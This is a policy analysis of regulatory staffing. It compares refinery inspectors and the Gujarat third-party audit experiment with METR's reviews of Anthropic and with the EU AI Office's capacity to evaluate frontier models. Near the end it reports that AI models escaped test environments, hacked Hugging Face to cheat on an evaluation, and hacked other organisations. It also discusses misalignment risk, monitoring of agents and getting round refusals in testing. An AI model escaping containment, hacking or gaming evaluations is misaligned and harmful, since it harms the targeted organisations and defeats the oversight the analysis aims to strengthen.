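The table shows an estimate of the yearly cost of a team of five inspectors, one for each kind of specialist on a British refinery team. The estimate is based on California's 2021 inspector salary and Chevron's 2012 refinery salary, plus 34 percent for benefits, which is California's figure. It is also based on the assumption that each inspector trains for two years and then works for eight, which adds a quarter to the cost of each working year. The final 50 percent, for managers, travel, offices and lawyers, is a guess.

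| Yearly cost of five inspectors | At inspector pay ($124,512) | At refinery pay ($187,630) |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $623,000 | $938,000 |
| With benefits | $834,000 | $1,257,000 |
| With training | $1,043,000 | $1,571,000 |
| With other costs | $1,564,000 | $2,357,000 |

The NRC's budget provides a rough check. Nieh told senators that the agency had cut about $9 million and 40 posts from its oversight programme. If the $9 million was the cost of those 40 posts, each cost about $225,000, and five would cost about $1.1 million.

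If each inspector works 1,000 inspection hours a year, a team could give five refineries a 1,000-hour inspection every year. California's 14 refineries would need nearly three teams, which would cost $4.4 million a year at inspectors' pay rates or $6.6 million at refinery pay rates. The lower figure is about $313,000 per refinery. If refinery benefits also cost 34 percent of salary, Chevron paid that much for 1.25 of the employees who dealt with inspectors.

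To compare this with the cost of accidents, suppose that preventing a death is worth $10 million, a round number close to those American agencies use. Preventing the 15 deaths at Texas City would then be worth $150 million, enough to pay for the more expensive version for over 20 years. But most refineries never have such an accident. Refinery releases killed 52 employees between 1992 and 2007, a rate of about one death every three years among 14 refineries, or $3.4 million a year. Even if inspectors prevented all of those deaths, the benefit would be less than the cost of the cheaper version.

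The financial case therefore depends on other harm, such as injuries, damage, lost production and illness among neighbours. About 15,000 people sought treatment after the Richmond fire. If treating each of them cost $1,000, medical care alone would come to $15 million, more than the cheaper version costs in three years. If a major accident costs $500 million in total, even the more expensive version would pay for itself by preventing one every 75 years. That seems achievable, although no study has measured how many major accidents expert inspectors prevent.

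Expert inspection is much harder to afford at every hazardous site than at only the high-risk ones. Giving each of OSHA's 8,970 process safety sites 1,000 hours of inspection every three years would cost about $935 million a year at California's inspector pay, compared with OSHA's entire 2026 budget of $629 million. The same inspections at only the 493 sites on the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 high-risk list would cost about $51 million a year. Congress could afford that, but OSHA would still have to find 164 specialists, and California couldn't fill ten posts.

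## Whether outside auditors can stand in for public inspectors

A government that can't find 164 specialists may let private auditors inspect instead. The Indian state of Gujarat did this for industrial pollution, and a later experiment there measured how truthfully the auditors reported.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that ordinary inspections were failing to control pollution, and ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Many of these plants had to hire a certified private firm, whose auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate if it filed inaccurate reports.

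Under the audit system described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently took only some of the measurements. The regulator didn't believe the reports, so its staff hardly read them.

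The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
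- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At plants under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a reading just below it. Under the new rules, the rate of false reports was 80 percent lower, or about 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

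About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The plants had good reason to fear an accurate report. Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 of the regulator's own inspections to 4,269 penalties and other actions, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The auditors were therefore informing a public authority that already inspected and punished plants.

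The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can pay the auditor to change them. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might not get the same results.

### Rechecking a judgement about management

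Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters in safety management too, as it did in the experiment. An auditor who hopes for another contract has the same reason to be lenient when judging a company's reviews of changes as when measuring its smoke emissions.

Repeating a safety audit is harder than repeating an emissions test. Two testers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers unless the plant has changed something, but two engineers can honestly disagree about whether it is safe to run a reactor hotter.

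A regulator can still recheck the factual parts of a management audit, for example by confirming a few dates or asking the operators listed as interviewed what they discussed with the auditor. These checks would catch an auditor who hadn't done the work, but not one who read Chevron's 2006 review carefully and saw nothing wrong with leaving the old pipe in place.

Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm. If an auditor's fee depended on agreeing with a second team, the safest approach would be to guess what most auditors would conclude. An auditor who was alone in noticing that part of a pipe was corroding faster than the rest would lose money for reporting it.

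Gujarat's auditors also seem to have lacked motive more than ability, since their reports improved once they were paid for accuracy. Canada's rail inspectors and the FAA's inspectors at Boeing weren't paid by the companies they inspected, but they often failed to connect one fault with another. Changing who pays auditors would do little to correct that failure.

The staff savings depend on how many of the outside auditors' visits the regulator repeats. The hypothetical authority with 300 sites would need 60 inspectors to make every visit itself, but only 6 to repeat one in ten of the auditors' visits, or 12 to repeat one in five, as in Gujarat.

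### Accredited auditors in American waters

Companies that produce oil and gas in American federal waters must have their whole safety management system audited at least every three years. At first they could use their own staff if they showed that the team was qualified. Since June 2015 an accredited outside firm has had to lead the audit, according to *Information to Lessees (ITL) and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases* (2015) from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore regulator.

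Under the rules in the eCFR, BSEE approves an accreditation body, which assesses and accredits the audit firms. In 2015 it approved the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry organisation. Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates* reported that the center was the only approved accreditor at the time. The operator sends the audit report to BSEE, which holds the operator responsible for fixing any problems.

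The operator hires the auditor, so this arrangement resembles Gujarat's old rules more than its new ones. Accreditation gives some protection, but Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates. However, there is no comparable evidence that offshore auditors file false reports. An oil company has a lot to lose from a blowout and may want an auditor who finds faults.

Even if every auditor is honest, BSEE's staff have to judge whether the accreditor's standard is high enough, whether an audit looked at the right things, and whether the operator's plan will correct what the auditor found. They also have to notice problems that recur across many audits. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* recommended that auditors of well-documented systems spend less time on the system's design and more on whether the operator applies it effectively to its own risks. It also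 recommended that every plan for correcting a deficiency include steps for finding the root causes.

Government inspectors had much the same problems at Canadian railways and Boeing, and hiring private auditors doesn't seem to have solved them. One audit firm would also have had difficulty seeing the pattern across the industry, whereas BSEE receives every operator's reports. BSEE has continued to study these reports, and its *Latest SEMs News* announces an analysis of the fourth cycle of audits.

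Reviewing audits well takes fewer people than conducting them. But an official who has only read audits will struggle to tell whether an auditor missed something on the platform, so BSEE also needs inspectors who go offshore. *Offshore* described the audits as a supplement to the agency's other inspections and enforcement.

### Independent verification in British waters

Britain's independent and competent persons have a narrower job, because they verify only safety-critical equipment, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. The company must record any reservations the verifier expresses.

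The company appoints the verifier, who may be an employee if they are sufficiently independent of the people responsible for the equipment. This safeguard would be weak without HSE inspectors, who can ask to see the verifier's reservations and what the company did about them, and so can find out if a manager overruled the verifier.

The work is more like measuring a chimney than judging management. Whether a shutdown valve closes within the required time can be tested, and an inspector who doubts the result can ask the crew to close it again. British inspectors still examine the company's management themselves.

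British practice therefore supports using outsiders to test equipment, which gives public inspectors more time to examine how managers make decisions, but it offers little support for outsourcing both jobs. HSE also needs engineers who can tell whether a verifier's reservation about a valve is serious. A regulator with only auditors and lawyers would have to trust whichever side argued better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

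Outside evaluators already examine AI developers, but usually without the support of a large public inspectorate. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. It has repeatedly reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In these reports, Anthropic uses evidence to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low, so the reports serve much the same purpose as a safety case.

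In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the risk that models would cause catastrophic harm by acting on goals their developer didn't intend. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

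This judgement of Anthropic's management was much less favourable than the agreement about risk suggests. A factory that stores very little of a dangerous chemical may be safe even if its managers are careless, but it won't stay safe if they order more. If METR was right about why the risk was low, a more capable model could make Anthropic's conclusion wrong even if the safeguards stayed the same. A regulator who asked only whether the current risk was acceptable would miss this.

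The review also shows how much an outside auditor's judgment depends on access. METR described the review as relatively lightweight because it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Yet that version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a skilled and independent expert who read only the published report could have judged the monitoring too favorably.

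METR's earlier work is better evidence of the value of skill. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A careful generalist could have found the missing answer, but judging how little the survey proved took more experience, and METR drew on its own research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

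METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question. A reviewer without its own tests would have had to either reject a conclusion that was probably right or accept it for bad reasons. British assessors of safety reports have a similar problem until an inspector visits the plant.

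In November METR reviewed the same kind of risk again, with much better access. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company sets such a threshold so that it acts before the danger arrives, but it has an obvious reason to decide that its models haven't crossed the threshold yet. An outsider with access to the data can dispute that decision. The two reviews covered different reports and models, so they don't show how much of the disagreement was due to the better access.

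Red-teaming an AI company's internal monitoring systems can take longer than a factory inspection. The exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) took two researchers three weeks, or about 30 inspector-days.

### What evaluators may see and publish

For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write a milder review, and readers can't see what the reviewer chose to leave out.

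By then, Anthropic had announced different terms for later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised a METR team access like that of its own employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but it can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

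METR's six staff at Anthropic are a substantial presence, about three times the average number of resident inspectors at an American nuclear site. But they are there because Anthropic invited them, whereas a nuclear plant can't remove its resident inspectors, who work for an agency that can take away the plant's licence.

A company's power to remove information has already limited what an outside auditor could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers, which may well be true. METR could tell readers that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

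Outsiders know what METR concluded but can't repeat most of the reasoning. In Gujarat, the audits showed hundreds of plants just within the legal limit. Researchers learned how many of those readings were false by sending someone else to measure again.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, made a similar point before these cuts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company. She also thinks it is too early to talk of auditing in the usual sense, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. Evaluators should therefore investigate and produce new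 evidence, not just check what the company has written.

If she is right, an AI evaluator has a harder job than a chemical plant auditor, who at least has engineering standards to work from. It would also be unwise to make evaluation a routine service that a developer buys from the cheapest qualified firm, because the firm could complete a checklist without learning much about the risk.

Public officials could check the evaluators' work by reviewing the confidential evidence and repeating part of the analysis, so the evidence would not have to be published where competitors could see it. The officials would need to be able to do some of the work that evaluators such as METR do. The EU has a scientific panel that can advise its officials, and some American bills would license evaluators. A government would still need staff who could decide what to do when two qualified evaluators disagreed.

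### How many evaluators there are and who pays them

AI evaluators have no generally accepted qualification, so nobody can count them the way OSHA counts its inspectors. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said she would like a team many times larger, but that a lack of suitable people, rather than money, held it back. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

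The same few people have to cover several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents working inside developers, included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Putting six people in each company would take 24 of METR's 35 staff, and some of the 35 presumably have other work to do. SE Gyges, a critic of the arrangement, thinks only a tiny fraction of the staff work directly on evaluating models.

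Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. But these evaluators may not be interchangeable. A biologist who can test whether a model gives useful advice about viruses may know little about how a company should monitor thousands of AI agents, so a regulator would have to count evaluators separately for each skill.

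A team of five on METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 would cost about $2.5 million a year in pay. With the same allowances for benefits, training and other costs as the refinery team, the total would be about $6.3 million, or $25 million for a team at each of the four companies. That is an upper estimate, and any large government could afford it. But ordinary public pay scales don't include salaries that high, which gives outside evaluators an advantage over regulators in hiring.

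Outside evaluators are also short of experts. Unlike the chemical industry, AI has no large reserve of them in consultancies and insurance companies. If Barnes can't fill posts at these salaries, a law requiring every developer to hire an outside evaluator would at first increase demand for the same people. Some developers would probably end up with evaluators who knew much less than METR's.

The small number of evaluators also makes it harder to keep them independent. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have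 invested in Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges suggests that the grant-maker probably intended the RAND money for METR, but this goes beyond the evidence, and Gyges admits to having no proof. The more important objection is that Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. An evaluator who expects to come back next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if the company doesn't pay for the work.

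METR's published reviews are some evidence against a serious bias in Anthropic's favor. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. But in the reviews from May, October and November, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, a conclusion that either an honest or a lenient evaluator could easily have reached. The best way to tell the difference would be to compare METR's reviews with those of a second team that had the same access but different funding. No such comparison is public so far.

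A government could apply parts of the Gujarat reform now. It could charge developers a fee, as California does with refineries, use that money to pay evaluators, and assign them to companies. Developers could then no longer choose a friendly evaluator or dismiss a harsh one. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, where the trial had dozens of audit firms to draw on. If only two or three organisations can do the work, each developer will soon get the same evaluators again.

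## What the EU AI Office can check with its present staff

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can require AI developers to provide evidence. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it is the only body that can enforce them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By contrast, authorities in 27 countries share the work of inspecting Seveso sites.

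### What the Office has to judge

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must address risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

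Developers can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. By September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Under the code's safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework for all its work and a model report that applies the framework to one model. It must also make particular people responsible for the risks, and track and report serious incidents. A careful generalist can check part of each task, but checking the rest takes more knowledge.

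| What the company provides | What a generalist can check | What takes more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whether it covers every required risk | Whether the danger thresholds are low enough |
| Model report | Whether the company tested the version it released | Whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model do harm |
| Assigned responsibilities | Whether somebody holds each job | Whether that person could really stop a release |
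| Incident reports | Whether they arrived on time | Whether the company found the cause |

Suppose a model report concludes that the model gives little useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A lawyer can confirm that the company ran a test and that the score was below the company's own limit. But the score may be low only because the model refused to answer, and a tester who knew how to get round refusals might have obtained much more help. To judge the result, the Office needs an official who understands such techniques and one who knows which steps in making a weapon are hard.

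### Powers to ask, test and restrict

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that officials would normally use in order. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Office can require documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer then has to provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require a developer to obey the law or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

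The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company solely for refusing to answer an information request, wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

On paper, the Office has more power than California's refinery inspectors, who couldn't make Chevron replace a pipe once the company had reviewed the change. But under Article 93, the Office can make a developer that has otherwise complied reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. To use its strongest power over a company whose paperwork is in order, it therefore needs people who can test models and defend the results.

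The three articles don't include a right to enter a developer's premises. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could bring in the kind of internal warning that regulators never saw at Richmond. But an official in Brussels will mostly see what the company sends and how the model behaves when queried, while resident nuclear inspectors can walk round the plant on any ordinary day.

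A developer under investigation may also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This avoids a long legal fight, but officials have to decide whether the promised safeguards would work, with the company's specialists arguing that they would.

### Reconciling the headcounts

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The most widely repeated figure for the Office's staff, 36, is too low because it refers only to the unit that evaluates models. It comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person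 team*.

The figures of 36 and 40 are probably two counts of the same unit, perhaps from different months or with different rules about who counts as staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a third figure, 71, which includes a second unit that deals with regulation and compliance. It also reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027.

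| When | Staff | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | the whole Office |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | the whole Office |
| June 2026 | more than 40 | the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | probably the same unit |
| Start of August 2026 | 71 | the safety unit and the compliance unit |
| During 2027 (expected) | about 111 | the same two units |

McNeil wrote in July that 38 more people would begin monitoring companies. These are very likely the same posts that Politis expects in 2027, so adding both figures to the 71 would count them twice. Forkast put the whole Office at roughly 165, which equals the old count of 125 plus the 40 new posts. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to recruit 53 people, but some of them would run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

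Even the 71 have other work, because the Office also enforces copyright and transparency rules. It supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Before enforcement began, Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office. The best figure for staff who mainly work on severe risks is therefore about 40, and some of them must be managers.

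### Staff per company

The systemic-risk class probably contains between 5 and 30 companies, and 15 is a reasonable working assumption. It almost certainly includes most of the five companies that Euractiv asked about the Office's safety questions for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. Some Chinese developers probably belong to it too. The Office has sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, but the copyright rules also cover less capable models.

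| Staff | Per company if there are 5 | If there are 15 | If there are 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit (40) | 8.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Both units (71) | 14.2 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Both units in 2027 (111) | 22.2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Chemical regulators have far fewer inspectors per site than the AI Office has staff per company. California had one process safety inspector for every 243 sites at the time of the Richmond fire. In September 2025, OSHA had 629 inspectors, which would have been only one for every 14 process safety sites even if they had done no other work. Britain's offshore regulator, which American reformers admired, had about one inspector for every three installations. If the AI Office's safety unit had to supervise 30 companies, it would still have nearly four times as many staff per company as the British regulator had inspectors per installation.

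So coverage isn't the problem. The Office could put every developer in the class on its calendar each year.

However, the comparison makes the Office look better staffed than it is, because a company takes much more work to inspect than a site. Chevron had several refineries, so staff per oil company would have been a poor measure of California's inspectorate. A large AI developer may likewise have many models in use and more in training, each with its own tests and safeguards.

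### How much depth 40 people can provide

The staffing formula works for AI developers if it includes new models as well as companies. The estimate below assumes that there are 15 companies and that each official can spend 125 days (1,000 hours) a year on examinations. Each company gets one yearly examination of how it manages safety, which takes 100 official-days, within the 80 to 150 that Britain spent on a refinery. These examinations alone require 12 officials.

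How much the Office can check depends on how often companies release models and how closely it examines each one. Ten days is enough to read a model report and send questions. In 40 days, a small team could repeat some of the company's tests. METR and Redwood Research spent about 30 days on OpenAI's internal monitoring alone. A full evaluation covering several risks might take 100 days.

| Work on each new model | Officials needed at 2 models per company a year | Officials needed at 6 models per company a year |
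|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 15 | 20 |
| 40 days | 22 | 41 |
| 100 days | 36 | 84 |

These totals include the yearly examination of management. The release rates and the days per model are assumptions, and smaller developers would need less time than the largest, but the table shows roughly where the limit is. Forty people can read everything the companies send and ask good questions about it. They could also repeat some tests on every model, if all 40 were examiners and nothing went wrong that year. They can't fully evaluate every model from companies that release one every two months.

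The Office doesn't have to treat all models alike. If it fully evaluated one model a year from each company and spent 10 days on each of the other five, it would need 30 officials. Advocates of a small office recommend this targeting, and it seems to suit AI better than chemicals because the Office has so few companies to rank. The Office would still have to notice when a supposedly minor update had made a model much more capable.

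### The call for 160

Outside groups want a much larger staff. The think tank Pour Demain found that the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement ahead. Christoph reports that the group recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter.

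Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for more staff sooner. He wrote in European Business Review in December 2024 that the two units should have over 200 by the end of 2025. Virkkunen had promised 200 for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Voss wanted the same ambition for AI. He also argued that the Office needs experts on every systemic risk, as well as lawyers and people who follow the market, all keeping pace with the technology.

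Parity with the team that enforces the platform law is a weak reason for a staff of 160, since that law covers different companies and duties. The argument about skills is better, and the staffing formula also gives the figure some support. If 84 officials evaluated models in depth, the Office would also need lawyers to defend its decisions, investigators for incidents and people to enforce the copyright rules, and the total could easily reach 160. If companies released two major models a year and the Office examined them more lightly, the 111 people expected in 2027 should be plenty. Choosing a number requires deciding how deep an ordinary evaluation should be. The Commission could help by publishing how many days its first evaluations take.

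The Commission has replied to concerns about capacity mainly by listing what it has. In June, Virkkunen cited the 140 staff, support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the powers about to take effect. According to Politis, the new posts followed concerns among policymakers and experts that the Office was too small, so the criticism may have had some effect.

### Hiring people who can test models

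Funding a post doesn't guarantee that an expert will fill it, as California found with its refinery unit. Transformer reported that the Office's recent vacancies paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look. But METR has advertised salaries more than four times the top figure, and Transformer notes that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

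The top of the range is close to what California paid its refinery inspectors in 2021, but oil companies offered only about 50% more. The gap between AI Office and industry pay is so wide that a supplement like the £10,000 Britain gives its offshore inspectors would hardly narrow it.

Recruits also have to be EU citizens, and officials feel some pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that many in it preferred other cities to Brussels. Hiring took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser, for example, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

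The office has still attracted some good people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. The job has attractions besides salary, because it gives staff the legal power to question every leading developer.

A unit that seems big enough can still have too few specialists in one field. Suppose 24 of the 40 people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, but only 4 can judge tests for biological risk because so many specialise in cybersecurity. If those 4 have 500 days a year between them and each new model takes 10 days, they can examine 50 models a year. Fifteen companies releasing six models each that year would produce 90, so 40 would get no biological review.

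### Sixty outside experts and a €9 million contract

The Commission's scientific panel could fill some of these gaps. Its 60 independent experts advise the Office and the national authorities, and a formal warning from them can lead to an evaluation. The panel first met in summer 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. In November they met the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Act's advisory forum to discuss how the bodies could work together. No warning or model evaluation by the panel has been publicly reported yet.

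If each of the panel's 60 experts can spare 10 days a year, together they provide only 600 days, as much as 5 full-time officials. The panel is therefore more useful for its rare skills than for the amount of work it can do. A virologist who spends a week on one difficult model report may save the Office from hiring someone it would need only occasionally, though an official still has to know when to ask for that help.

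In July 2025 the Office also invited bids for technical support in assessing systemic risks, with a budget of €9 million, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. A team of five at METR's top salary would cost about $6.3 million a year with overheads, so the budget would pay for such a team for less than two years. It would last longer if the contractors could find experts who would work for less.

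### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that providers in the systemic-risk class received extra questions about their stricter duties.

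Virkkunen told Euractiv that these questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said the Office didn't send the questions to some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months.

The Office had already written to more than 30 companies about copyright, although AI Founders predicted that so few officials would act on complaints rather than supervise systematically. Checking the companies' answers takes far more work than sending the requests. A written answer can show that a procedure is "present" and perhaps "suitable" on SM ICG's aviation scale. To find out whether it is "effective", officials may have to test the safeguards by attacking them.

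The Office faced a harder case after the summer's accidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

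That decision is a good sign, because somebody at the Office read the documents closely enough to see what was missing. By contrast, Transport Canada's Quebec office never checked whether a railway had kept its promise.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. To assess the answer about monitoring, an official needs to know the research on it about as well as the people who wrote the answer.

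### Whether the Office can keep up

Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Office was still collecting basic facts. This isn't slow by the standards of European enforcement. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act within months, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The platform team was also larger and could draw on long experience in competition law.

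Models change much faster than platforms or refineries. A refinery will usually be much the same after an inspector has spent four months on a report, but an AI developer may have replaced its model in that time. Even METR, with skilled staff and a cooperative company, published its opinion of Anthropic's July risks in October. The Office must also allow time for formal letters, legal deadlines and replies.

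The AI Office can reduce the problem by judging things that outlast a model, such as the safety framework, who has authority to stop a release, and how the company decides that a test was good enough. If these are sound, the next model should be safer too. This old argument for inspecting management systems is stronger where the product changes every few months. But weak tests of the current model are often the best evidence of weak management, so the Office still needs to evaluate some models.

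Critics want the AI Office to do more than ask questions. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, an open letter signed by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, called on the Commission to make full use of the new powers. In November, Pour Demain and other groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about how much computing power a company used or how a model scored in a test.

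Those are sensible places to start because officials can recheck such figures, as was done with chimney readings in Gujarat. The Office could pick a random fifth of the scores in model reports and repeat the tests, without telling companies in advance which ones. If a typical report contained 20 scores and each repeat took 2 days, checking 90 reports would take 720 days of work, which would require about 6 officials. Developers would then have a reason to report carefully even in the fields the Office did not check.

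On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company facing a recall would send its best engineers and lawyers to contest it, and the Office would have to show why its evaluation was right.

### Models that no customer has used

More evaluators won't help if the law doesn't give them access to the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), argues that the duties therefore start with release, and that a model that escapes during internal testing may fall outside them. The models that attacked other companies over the summer were in testing at the time, so the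 question affects the case the Office is pursuing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt.

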